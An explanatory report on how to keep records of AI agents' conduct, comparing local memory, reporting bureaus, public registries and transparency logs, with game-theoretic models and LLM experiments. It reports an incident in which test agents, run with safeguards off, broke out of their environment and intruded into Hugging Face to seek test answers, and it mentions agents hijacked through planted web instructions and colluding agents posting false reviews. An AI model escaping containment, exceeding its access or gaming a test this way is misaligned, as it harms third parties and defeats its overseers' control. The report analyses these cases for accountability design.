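# Centralized registries or local reputation for tracking the reliability of AI agents

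## What a record of an agent's conduct is, and who keeps it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, for example by buying goods, sending messages or running code. Agents now deal with companies, people and other agents that have never met them, and some agents behave badly. A conduct record is a stored set of reports on what an agent did, good or bad, which others can consult before dealing with it. Each party could keep its own record, a bureau could pool reports from its members, a single registry could publish them to everybody, or the reports could go into a log that outsiders can audit. The choice matters because a record that warns people about a bad agent can also spread false accusations or expose the people whose agents it tracks.

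### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as an autonomous agent system that carried out thousands of actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", or temporary, isolated computing environments. Using AI, the company reconstructed the timeline within hours from more than 17,000 logged events. It still could not tell which model drove the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model that anyone can download. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

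Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off, and the agents had broken out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

Nobody reached that conclusion through a register of agents. OpenAI's later technical report describes a roundabout route. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI staff to odd behaviour in a test run, but they did not connect it to the breach. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account that the agents had used on a third company's storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation it had found the same storage account and the name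 of an OpenAI server.

This worked because both firms had good logs and were willing to compare them. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that a malicious operator who covers its tracks, or an AI with no human behind it, could leave the victim with nobody to pursue.

A record-keeper has to separate three questions about the episode: who is responsible, what happened, and who needs to know. On 20 July the two firms settled who was responsible. What happened became clear only in late August, when the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. The previous understanding had been one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). As for who needed to know, Hugging Face told the authorities and its users. OpenAI found that the agents had also got into four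 accounts on four other services, and promised to notify the owners of those services directly. Everybody else had to rely on blog posts and the press.

### Why a list of agents is not enough

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who can answer for it. The provider is the company that builds or operates the agent. OpenAI was both in July, but when a shop rents a purchasing agent from a software company, the shop is the principal and the software company is the provider. A relying party is anyone who consults a record to decide whether to deal with an agent. An identifier is the name, number or key a record is attached to.

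An identity registry is a list of which agents exist and who answers for them. It addresses responsibility and nothing else. Suppose the July agents had carried registered identifiers. Hugging Face could then have looked up OpenAI on the first day, but it would have learned nothing about how those agents had behaved before. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and those signals sat in its own files. (The supposition is also generous. Burglars do not sign the visitors' book, and any record of conduct will be more use against agents that ask to come in than against agents that break in.)

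Existing registries mostly record only an agent's identity and capabilities. In *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) compared five of them, ranging from Microsoft's managed directory for companies to "agent cards", files in which agents describe their own skills and how to connect to them. The criteria were security, authentication, scalability and maintenance, and did not include agents' past behaviour.

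Flanagan (2026), a specialist in digital identity, makes the same point about software in general in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writing that knowing which software is making a request "tells me remarkably little" about whether to allow it. Certification does not settle that question either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how TRUSTe, a firm that certified the privacy policies of websites, often skipped the checks. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because certification was most useful to sites with a lot to hide.

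### Why agents are hard to keep a record on

Unlike a bank that turns down a borrower, someone who turns down an agent can't be confident that only one of it exists. The agent's operator can copy it a thousand times, fork it into two versions that diverge, or merge several agents into one.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate where this leads with an invented story in *How to Count AIs*. In 2030 a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents from other companies, and one of the agents approves a route through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, nobody claims the one that approved the route, and it is unclear even how many agents there were.

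Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They want both, because penalizing the wrong AI will not deter the one that did the harm. A conduct record similarly depends on lasting identity, since a report is useful as a warning only if the agent it describes still exists and still behaves the same way.

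The agent that a record describes is often no longer around. Hadfield and colleagues ask for an identification scheme that works for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as 20 years, and a report on a 20-millisecond agent can help only if it is attached to something that lasts longer. Agents can also be copied, and *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) asks whether two processes that receive the same memory are both the original. A relying party cannot tell by watching them, because the same prompt can produce materially different actions on successive runs, and so, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes, behaviour cannot serve as a signal of identity.

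The name can also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. Operators routinely move an agent to a newer or cheaper model and keep its instructions and stored memories, assuming it will behave as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on three open-weight models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave each model the same persona, an office assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. They first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a multiple-choice dilemma from one of 12 regulated fields and challenged its answer.

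Across 5,760 runs, including control runs without the persona and memories, every model promised to comply. But some model swaps significantly changed the rate of actual compliance, while others made no measurable difference. The persona and memories helped one model a great deal and the other two hardly at all. A test of three models on one benchmark cannot show how often this happens to agents in commercial use, but it does show that a good record earned on one model may not carry over to the next, and that asking the agent will not reveal the change. New instructions or new tools could plausibly have a similar effect. Operators can also do the reverse and give an old agent a new name, which lets it abandon a bad reputation, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes.

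### What a report can attach to

A report has to attach to something, and there are five candidates. The July intrusion shows how differently they come out.

| Level | What it covers | In the July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy, with its own history and tools | Each of roughly 700 agents |
| Deployed agent | The model, instructions, memory and tools that an operator offers under one name | None, since this was an internal test |
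| Model | The trained system underneath | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model |
| Provider | The company that builds or operates the agent | OpenAI |
| Principal | The party on whose behalf the agent acts | OpenAI |

Reports on instances are precise but nearly useless once the instance is gone. Reports on models and providers stay useful for longer, but they don't distinguish between agents that use the same model or provider. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to the public at the time, and OpenAI says the test settings did not reflect the commercial product, which has safeguards that the test agents lacked. A negative report on the model would therefore have counted against every customer's agent that used it. Leaving the tests off the model's record would also have been wrong, because they had just shown what the model would do without the safeguards.

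The right level for a record depends on why the agent misbehaved. If a swindler starts a new agent every morning, only a record on the principal will carry over from one agent to the next. If an attacker hijacks an honest firm's agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads, the firm has done nothing wrong, and the fault may lie with that one instance or with a model that is too easy to fool. The relying party that files the report will usually see the bad behaviour but not its cause, and this seems to me the hardest part of the problem to solve by design.

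### The proposal for agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of the idea, though it credits earlier papers with preliminary sketches. It compares an AI system's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and leads to its incident and maintenance history. Regulators and airlines can use that history to judge whether the plane is safe.

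An ID for an AI system would do the same for an instance, which in 2024 meant roughly one chat session. The ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string that names both the system and the instance, and attributes such as past incidents, test results, the instance's instructions, or other instances it has started. Incidents can attach at several levels, including combinations as narrow as all incidents involving both hospitals and one dated version of GPT-4.

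Agent IDs are meant to help platforms track and discourage abuse. In one scenario, an agent that makes recommendations starts to malfunction, spams discussion forums and overloads the services it visits. Each service reads the agent's ID, blocks the agent and notifies the deployer (the company that runs it). The deployer sees several complaints about the same ID, investigates, and may shut the agent down. Without the ID, a service could revoke the agent's access key, but the agent could move on to the next service.

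Chan and colleagues also offer tentative rules for copying and change:

- An instance that a user saves and reloads keeps its old ID, because its past incidents may still be relevant.
- When a conversation branches in two, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the common ancestor.
- A composite of several instances gets a new ID with links to its parts.
- A fine-tuned system, meaning one with further training, gets a new system identifier that links back to the original, and a change of underlying model also calls for a new system identifier.

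The last rule would deal with the model swaps that Kang and colleagues tested, if operators follow it, but other kinds of evasion are easy. A user can paste the contents of an old session into a new one, which loses the link to the ancestor, and people who run agents on their own machines have no deployer to issue an ID. The tail number analogy is also weak here, since an aircraft can't be copied and lasts far longer than most chat sessions. The paper partly concedes this. It suggests linking incidents to the whole system for now, and adding records for single instances if instances come to last longer. It recommends limited experiments in areas such as large payments and contact with humans, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

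The paper explains how existing technology such as digital signatures could stop an attacker from altering an ID, forging one, or attaching a genuine one to the wrong agent. Its larger omission, which is deliberate, is whether the relying party should trust whoever wrote the ID and whether the contents are accurate. This leaves open who would keep the planned database of incidents and who could write in it. These questions became more pressing in 2026, when governments and researchers proposed identification schemes for agents.

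### Four places to keep the record

With local memory, each relying party keeps its own record of agents' conduct and judges agents by its own dealings with them. It may also consider reports from other parties it trusts.

A reporting bureau collects reports from its members and sells or returns the pooled record to them. Credit bureaus do this for lenders, who want to know how a borrower has treated other lenders.

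A public registry is a single shared record of agents' conduct that anyone can read. A newcomer with no contacts or membership can see the same information as the largest platform.

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can only add to, designed so that outsiders can detect if anyone removes or alters an entry. It is modeled on certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to verify websites' identities.

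These designs can be combined, because storing reports, proving that nobody has altered them and deciding what they mean are separate jobs. A bureau could store its members' reports and put a fingerprint of each one (a short code computed from the text) into a transparency log, so that it could not later rewrite a report unnoticed. Each member could decide how much weight to give a complaint from a competitor. Members could use the log to check that the complaint had not changed since its fingerprint was recorded, but not whether it was true.

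## Local memory, where each party judges from its own dealings

The simplest record of an agent's conduct is the relying party's own memory of it. A shop that has served the same purchasing agent forty times knows whether the agent paid on time or kept disputing charges. The shop can use that knowledge without joining a registry, adopting a common format or asking permission, and most of it is already in the shop's order history.

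### What first-hand evidence is good for

A relying party that counts only its own dealings is hard to mislead with false ratings. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. A buyer who went only by personal experience would have treated all three as strangers. A swindler can still win such a buyer's trust by behaving well for a while, but has to do so again through real deals with each new victim.

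First-hand evidence also tends to come from the kind of work a party needs done. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a design proposal for marketplaces of coding agents, gives the hypothetical example of an agent with 500 debugging jobs and a 92% success rate. A newer agent has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and human experts confirmed its 85% success rate on the audits. A single overall score would probably send a security audit of software that handles $10 million to the first agent, although success at debugging is weak evidence of skill at auditing. The paper proposes separate shared records for each type of work. A firm that judges agents by its own past audits doesn't need to separate the records, because they all concern auditing.

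Local memory also means there is no central database for an attacker to break into or corrupt. *Decentralized Reputation Management for cooperating Software Agents in open Multi-Agent Systems* (Grünert, Hudert and colleagues, 2006) makes a similar argument for spreading ratings over many computers. Agents in that system share ratings, but each relies first on its own view of a partner and uses other agents' ratings as a fallback.

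Finally, local memory limits the harm from a mistake. If a shop mistakes a delayed payment for fraud, only that shop stops dealing with the agent. Such mistakes will be common because it is hard to tell a dishonest agent from an honest one that somebody has hijacked.

### The beta rule

A relying party still has to turn its memories into a decision. Jøsang and Ismail's rule for this is short enough to use by hand. After s good dealings and f bad ones, the expected reliability of the partner is

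(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

Eight good dealings and two bad ones give (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every level of reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is the same as crediting each stranger with one imaginary good dealing and one imaginary bad one. A complete stranger gets 0.5, and a single good dealing raises that to 0.67 rather than to a perfect score.

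The rating is the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each level of reliability is. Two good dealings and no bad ones also give 0.75, but with a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with about 0.12 after ten dealings. A cautious firm might therefore give a large order to the agent with ten dealings and a small one to the agent with two.

Jøsang and Ismail add several refinements. One reduces the weight of older dealings by a constant factor with each new dealing. With a factor of 0.8, eight good dealings followed by two bad ones give a rating of 0.57, while two bad ones followed by eight good ones give 0.80. This suits agents whose operators can change the underlying model overnight, although the rating falls only after something has gone wrong. Another refinement gives large transactions more weight, so that an agent can't build a good record on trivial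 purchases and then use it to cheat on a large one.

The rule can also take in advice, discounted by how far the relying party trusts the adviser. Suppose a shop has had eight good and two bad experiences with an adviser, who now reports eight good and two bad dealings with some agent. The shop counts the report as two good dealings and half a bad one, which gives the agent 0.67. Advice from a complete stranger counts for nothing, however many dealings the stranger reports. (Trust-flow methods extend this idea to long chains of advisers.)

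Rare disasters are a harder problem for anyone relying on a private record. If an agent leaks customer data once in every 200 dealings, a shop that has dealt with it 20 times has a 90% chance of having seen no leaks, and will then rate it at 0.95. A hundred shops with 20 dealings each would have seen about ten leaks between them, but no shop could learn that from its own record.

### When a private memory deters cheating

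A record can also make agents, or the people who run them, behave better. How well local memory does this depends on how often the same parties meet.

Suppose an agent makes one deal per round and earns v from each honest deal. A dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars to it now, where δ is below 1. In any round, it meets a given partner with probability p. If it cheats that partner for an extra gain of g, the partner never deals with it again, but nobody else finds out. In present value, the agent then loses an expected p·v·δ from the next round, p·v·δ² from the round after, and so on, for a total of p·v·δ/(1−δ). The agent gains nothing overall by cheating if g is at most that total.

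With v = $1, δ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the limit is $0.99. If everyone learned of the offence, the limit would be $99, because the agent would lose all its future deals instead of one in a hundred. The table shows how the limit changes with the partner's share of the agent's business and the agent's patience.

| Who refuses to deal with the agent afterwards | Largest gain deterred, δ = 0.99 | Largest gain deterred, δ = 0.9 |
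|---|---|---|
| A partner it meets once in 10,000 deals | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |
| A partner it meets once in 100 deals | $0.99 | $0.09 |
| A partner it meets once in 10 deals | $9.90 | $0.90 |
| A partner it meets in half its deals | $49.50 | $4.50 |
| Everyone | $99 | $9 |

At δ = 0.99, the victim can deter a $20 theft only if it accounts for about a fifth of the agent's business. A supplier's sales agent may well depend that much on one customer, but a shopping agent that deals with thousands of websites does not, so it can cheat each of them once.

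The limits in the table are generous because they assume that the victim always notices. If it notices only half the time, every limit halves. The limits also assume that the agent has future dealings to lose. An agent that exists for only a few seconds has none, so the relevant patience is its operator's, and the operator loses nothing if its next agent uses a new name.

An honest agent loses the same amount if a false accusation against it lasts. It loses 99 cents of future business under local memory, and $99 if everyone believes the accusation. Spreading reports more widely therefore strengthens the deterrent but also increases the harm from false ones.

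### Honesty among strangers

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that strangers can sometimes sustain cooperation without a shared record, even when each knows only their own experience. The proof uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better still by cheating.

In Kandori's version, players meet at random and never learn whom they have met. Everyone cooperates until somebody cheats them, and from then on they cheat everybody. Each victim creates new victims, so the number of cheaters roughly doubles every round at first, and in a community of a thousand, cheating reaches nearly everyone within about a dozen rounds. The original offender soon starts meeting people who cheat too. A sufficiently patient player will foresee this and stay honest.

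*Lecture 16*, a set of university lecture notes (Pei 2023), points out that the first victim may not carry out this threat. The victim may prefer to go on cooperating, because that slows the spread while nearly everyone else is still honest. Kandori gets around this by assuming that anyone who cooperates with a cheat loses a lot, but in a large community the loss has to be implausibly high. The arrangement is also fragile, since a single slip ends cooperation for good.

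Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the threat more believable by adding an amnesty. After each round, a random number that everyone can see determines whether the cheating continues or everybody starts afresh. With the right odds, the punishment is harsh enough to deter a first offence but mild enough that victims no longer gain by withholding it. Occasional errors then do only temporary damage. Ellison also found that very patient players can manage without the random number. They split the rounds into, say, a hundred separate games, each played every hundredth round, so that cheating in one game doesn't spread to the others.

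This approach fails when a few players always cheat. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, describes a model in which each player has a small chance of being someone who cheats no matter what. In a large enough anonymous population, cooperation then collapses however patient the other players are. Because the population already contains some cheats, any one player's honesty has little effect on how others behave. An open market for agents will surely include some that always cheat.

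Recognising partners helps only if the same partners meet often. According to Wolitzky, pairs of players can keep each other honest when (1−δ) times the population size is small. The table above shows the same pattern, since a partner drawn at random from a larger population turns up less often.

A further difficulty in buying and selling is that the chain reaction never starts, because a buyer cheated by one seller has no reason to stop buying from the others, most of whom are still honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found a way around this, in which buyers overlook cheating during a long opening phase and retaliate only later, when they can assume that cheating has spread. A purchasing department seems unlikely to adopt that policy. It would be even stranger to instruct an agent to defraud its next supplier because the last one defrauded it, which is roughly what Kandori's scheme requires.

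Kandori's other main result looks more practical. A community can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement if every player carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with conduct, but somebody has to keep the labels up to date.

### Peers who compare notes

Relying parties can also tell each other what they have seen, without setting up a common record. In theory this helps a great deal, because news passed on in pairs can reach even a large population in a few rounds of conversation. Wolitzky reports that if partners exchange opinions of everyone else before each deal, the quantity that has to be small is (1−δ) times the logarithm of the population, rather than (1−δ) times the population itself. For 10,000 parties and δ = 0.99, that is about 0.09 instead of 100.

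But people need a reason to pass the news on truthfully. Wolitzky describes work by Ali and Miller in which shunning an offender temporarily can make honest reports worthwhile, but shunning the offender permanently cannot. A relying party that wants good information from its peers may therefore have to deal with offenders again after a time.

A more serious objection is that peers who judge for themselves may stop agreeing on who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that older models of reputation avoided this problem by assuming that a central authority assigns each reputation and the whole population adopts it. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) dropped that assumption and tested the "leading eight" social norms, which sustain cooperation when everyone shares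 the same opinions.

*Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes a simulation of 50 players, each of whom keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. One player at a time decides whether to give up 1 unit of payoff so that another player gains 5. The others see the decision 90% of the time, misread 5% of what they see, and update their lists.

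A single misreading can set off a series of disagreements. Suppose one player wrongly believes a second player is bad and refuses to help. Others who see the refusal think well of the second player, so they consider it selfish and lower their opinion of the first. Anyone who missed the refusal still thinks well of the first player, so the next decision about that player causes another disagreement. Under the "Stern Judging" norm, players' opinions of each other end up random, while under "Judging", everybody ends up thinking that everybody else is bad.

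Hilbe and colleagues then let players copy whichever strategies scored best, including always helping and never helping. Five of the eight norms led to little cooperation. The other three could persist, but cooperation typically stayed below 70%.

These results apply only partly to relying parties that share notes about agents. In the model, opinions drift apart because refusing to help can itself be an offence. A shop that turns away a suspicious purchasing agent does not normally damage its own reputation, so reports of unpaid bills or stolen data should lead to fewer such misunderstandings.

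All-or-nothing labels also cause some of the harm. Schmid found that making players more forgiving did not restore cooperation, but letting them keep graded scores and judge by a threshold did, even as errors became more frequent. The beta rule also produces a graded score, though not the same one as in the simulations. Communication may also help. In *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a news report on the study, Hilbe mentions early numerical evidence that it reduces errors and increases cooperation. The theory of private opinions is still less complete than the theory of shared ones. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out which norms remain stable when people make errors, but only for populations that share one public assessment.

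Schmid also let simulated players evolve their own balance between experience and hearsay. They came to rely on hearsay when they met only a few times and errors were rare, and on their own experience when they met many times and errors were more common. This seems a sensible rule of thumb for agents, since a firm can trust its own files on a regular supplier but needs outside help to judge a newcomer.

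### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test these ideas on agents that run on language models. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent writes a sentence or two about its partner, adds a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep dealing with that partner. It can also gossip to another agent, which updates its own notes.

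Twenty agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, played three games, five times each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that inconvenienced them but helped everyone. In the third, an investor gave money to a recipient, the money doubled, and the recipient could share it as agreed or keep more. Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

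| What the agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Written reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The second row is close to pure local memory, and it does nearly as well as the full system, where gossip added only two to four percentage points. But the conditions favoured this result. With only 20 agents, partners met again often, and an agent could drop a bad partner and stay with a good one. Some of the agents also started with instructions to care about the common good.

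About 90% of the agents' gossip in the energy-saving game was positive. One agent, for example, called another's view of the programme "just remarkable". Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who gossip more readily about bad behaviour. Relying parties would receive few warnings from such agents.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested the opposite case, in which local memory is useless. In their main game no two agents meet twice, so p is zero and no victim can retaliate. One agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to benefit another, and the recipient can then post a message about what happened, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. They ran the game with eight models, each instructed to pursue its own interest.

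Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated, and GPT-4o mini had the highest cooperation rate, at 36%. With gossip, rates ranged from 60% to 100%. They generally rose with the weight agents had to give to future rewards, consistent with the deterrence formula. When the agents knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly did not cooperate, even with gossip.

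Zhu and colleagues also tested the system with two agents that always cheated, praised each other and made false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience. First-hand memory therefore helps even a party that relies mostly on others' reports.

Each agent made only four decisions per run, and each model had only five runs, so some of the averages are rough. Qwen3's 69%, for example, has a standard error of 24 points. More importantly, every message went into a log that all the agents could read, so the setup was closer to a public registry with unreliable contributors than to a few trusted peers sharing their experiences. RepuNet's agents did gossip to one another, but they also met often enough to manage without gossip. Neither experiment covers the case most like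 an open market, where a relying party meets an agent for the first time and can ask only the few peers it trusts.

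## The credit bureau model, where members pool reports

Banks have long faced the same difficulty with borrowers. A bank that has never lent to an applicant has no records of its own on them, and the lenders that know the applicant are its competitors, so it gets a report from a credit bureau. According to *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999), American bureaus issued about 600 million reports in 1997 and covered virtually every household that applied for consumer credit.

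Several countries, especially in Europe, have "public credit registers", to which every bank must report under the central bank's supervision. They are called public because of who oversees them, but their readers are banks, so this report treats them as reporting bureaus rather than public registries.

### The life of a report

Suppose a purchasing agent orders $400 worth of printer parts and, once they arrive, tells the card company that they never came. The shop loses the parts and the money. The shop, or more likely its payment firm, would then send the bureau the agent's identifier, the date, the amount and a code for what went wrong.

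The bureau then has to work out whom the report is about. A credit bureau compares names, addresses and birth dates. An agent has none of these, so the bureau would need an identifier that the agent must show before it can buy, preferably linked to the principal so that the report still applies to the principal after the agent is gone. Identification matters a great deal because a lender that can recognise past defaulters can refuse them the next loan. In rural Malawi, where lenders had trouble establishing who a borrower was, Giné, Goldberg and Yang found in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification* that fingerprinting substantially raised repayment among the borrowers most likely to default.

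When the agent places its next order, the second shop sends the identifier to the bureau and gets back either the entries or a score computed from them. The principal should be able to see the entry and contest it, for instance with a courier's record that the parcel went to the wrong address. The bureau would then ask the shop that filed the report to confirm or withdraw it.

Finally, the entry expires, which seems lenient towards offenders but can also be defended as a deterrent. Padilla and Pagano cite work by Vercammen, who found that reputation matters less to borrowers as their credit histories lengthen, and therefore favoured stopping bureaus from releasing old information. The beta rule shows why. An agent with eight good dealings and no bad ones has a rating of 0.90, and one bad dealing cuts it to 0.82. For an agent with 998 good dealings, one bad dealing makes too small a difference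 to notice, cutting the rating from 0.999 to 0.998.

### What would count as a default

A loan has a due date, so a lender can define a default by how late a payment is, such as two months. Agents do many things besides borrow money, and the companies best placed to report on them see different parts of what they do. In the table below, an API host is a company that lets other software use its service through programmed requests.

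| Member | A plausible "default" | What the member cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Payment firm | A payment reversed on a false claim, or a purchase beyond the principal's spending limit | Whether the goods matched their description |
| Marketplace or other platform | An order the agent never fulfilled, or spam that continued after a warning | Deals that the parties finish elsewhere |
| API host | Use of somebody else's access key, or repeated attempts to reach data without permission | What the agent wanted the data for |

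Payment firms can report most easily, because they already record reversals in a standard form. Reporting spam takes more judgement, and platforms may disagree about whether a message is spam or marketing. A bureau that wanted comparable reports would probably have to start with a short list of offences that some system records, and exclude vaguer complaints such as "negotiated in bad faith".

A credit bureau for agents would also have to decide whether to record good conduct. PERC (2013), a research group that studies credit reporting, distinguishes "negative-only" reporting from "full-file" reporting, which adds positive information such as the date an account was opened, the debt outstanding, the credit limit and past inquiries by lenders. A full file on an agent would list its completed deals, their size and the kind of work.

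The inquiries could be useful too. Jappelli and Pagano, in *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing*, point out that a bureau can stop people from secretly borrowing from many banks at once. An agent could similarly place orders on credit with five hundred suppliers in an afternoon. No supplier would have anything bad to report yet, but the bureau would already have five hundred inquiries on file.

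### Why competitors would share

A lender that shares information about its customers gives its rivals something valuable. Pagano and Jappelli (1993), in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, asked when lenders would share anyway. In their model, each lender knows the borrowers in its own area but nothing about those who move in from elsewhere. If it joins a bureau, it learns about the newcomers from their previous lenders. Joining is therefore more valuable when borrowers move more often and differ more in quality, when the market is larger, and when information technology is cheaper. Lenders are reluctant to share when they fear new competitors, who could use the pooled records to identify good customers immediately.

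Sharing can also bring back safe borrowers. When lenders can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones, they charge everyone for the risk, and some safe borrowers give up on borrowing. Pagano and Jappelli find that a bureau increases lending in that situation.

Most of this favours bureaus for agents. An agent can visit many shops that have no record of it, its operator may be anyone from a careful bank to a thief, and reports cost almost nothing to send. The obstacle is that a marketplace already handling a large share of agents' business has little reason to share. It has seen most agents before, so it has the least to learn from other members, and its records would help its rivals. Brown and Zehnder's *The emergence of information sharing in credit markets* (2010) reports a laboratory experiment on voluntary sharing that is consistent with this. Lenders shared much more often when they had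 trouble telling good borrowers from bad, and less often when competition between them was stronger.

If the large players stay out, a government could make them report, as it does with banks. Jappelli and Pagano also compared countries and found that public registers are more likely where private bureaus have not appeared by themselves and where the law protects creditors poorly. Countries where lenders share information had more bank lending and fewer signs of default, whether they shared it through a private bureau or a public register. A comparison of countries can't prove that the sharing was the cause, but these results give no reason to prefer a private bureau to a compulsory register.

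### Why sharing less can deter more

One would expect a fuller file to make borrowers behave better. Padilla and Pagano show that it can do the opposite.

In the model, capable entrepreneurs repay with a probability that rises with their effort, while incapable ones never repay. Everyone borrows twice. At first no bank can tell the two types apart, but by the second loan each bank has learned the type of its own customers. It then charges a capable customer slightly less interest than a rival bank would have to charge.

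As an invented example, suppose 80% of borrowers are capable and repay 90% of the time, and banks must get back $100 on average for each $100 they lend. The table shows what a capable borrower would then owe on a second loan of $100.

| What banks tell each other | After repaying the first loan | After defaulting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $139 | $139 |
| Defaults only | $111 | Up to $389 |
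| Each borrower's type | $111 | $111 |

If banks share nothing, a rival sees only an average applicant, who repays 72% of the time, and must charge $139. If they share only defaults, a clean record proves that the borrower is capable, because incapable borrowers always default. But 20 of every 28 borrowers who default are incapable, so a rival would need to charge $389 to anyone who has defaulted, and the current bank can charge as much as the borrower's project can repay. If banks share types, the rival knows that a capable borrower who defaulted had bad luck, so the default costs the borrower nothing. A capable borrower therefore has an extra reason to try harder only when banks share defaults but not types.

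For an agent's operator, effort means testing and supervision. If the bureau's file included an auditor's finding that the agent is sound, shops might blame a data leak on bad luck, and the operator would lose less by allowing one. A file that lists only offences keeps the penalty high, but it is just as high for an honest operator whose agent was hijacked. Padilla and Pagano concede that sharing only defaults can push borrowers into more effort than is worthwhile. They suggest that lenders adjust how much they share, and how accurately, until the incentive is about right.

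The model relies heavily on the assumption that a clean record is evidence of honesty. If an operator can replace a bad identifier with a new one, a bureau that records only offences cannot tell whether an empty file belongs to an honest agent or to one that recently cheated under another identifier. A full file, which also records good work, at least shows which agents have a long history of it. A bureau for agents would therefore have more reason than a bank to want positive entries, unless it can tie every identifier to a principal.

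### The judge at the fair

Medieval merchants managed a pooled record with much less information. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the private judges who settled disputes at trade fairs such as those of Champagne. In the model, merchants meet a new partner each time and know nothing about one another.

Before a deal, each merchant can pay the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If one then cheats, the other can bring a case at a further cost, but only if he inquired before the deal. The judge may award damages but cannot collect them. If the loser refuses to pay, the judge records the unpaid judgment, and merchants who ask about him at later fairs will not deal honestly with him. When the fees are low enough and the merchants care enough about future trade, everyone does best by asking, trading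 honestly and paying any damages.

The system depends on the rule that only merchants who asked can sue. Without it, each merchant would save the fee and rely on the others' inquiries to keep partners honest, and soon nobody would ask. The list stays short because it leaves out honest deals, accusations, and even proven cheating if the cheat has paid for it.

A bureau for agents could use that definition of a default. It would record a default only when a principal refused to pay after a ruling, not whenever a shop complained. An operator whose agent was hijacked could then compensate the victim and keep a clean record, which wouldn't be possible if the bureau recorded raw complaints or scores. But someone would have to judge the disputes cheaply enough for a $400 order and perhaps for a 40-cent one, and merchants would have to trust a judge who could take bribes.

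### When pooling adds to local memory

Brown and Zehnder (2007), in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, set up a laboratory credit market where nobody could force a borrower to repay. They ran it with and without a registry of borrowers' conduct, and they varied whether borrowers and lenders could build a relationship by choosing to deal with each other again.

When borrowers and lenders could not form relationships and had no registry, the market collapsed because lenders rightly feared that borrowers would keep the money. Adding a registry significantly raised both repayment and lending. When relationships were possible, the registry had a negligible effect on repayment, since borrowers already had a reason to keep their lender happy. But the 2006 working paper reports that with a registry, borrowers and lenders formed fewer lasting relationships, and lenders could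 extract less profit from the ones they had. Presumably, a borrower with a good file could go to another lender. A registry would likewise make an honest AI agent less dependent on the only customer that knows it is honest.

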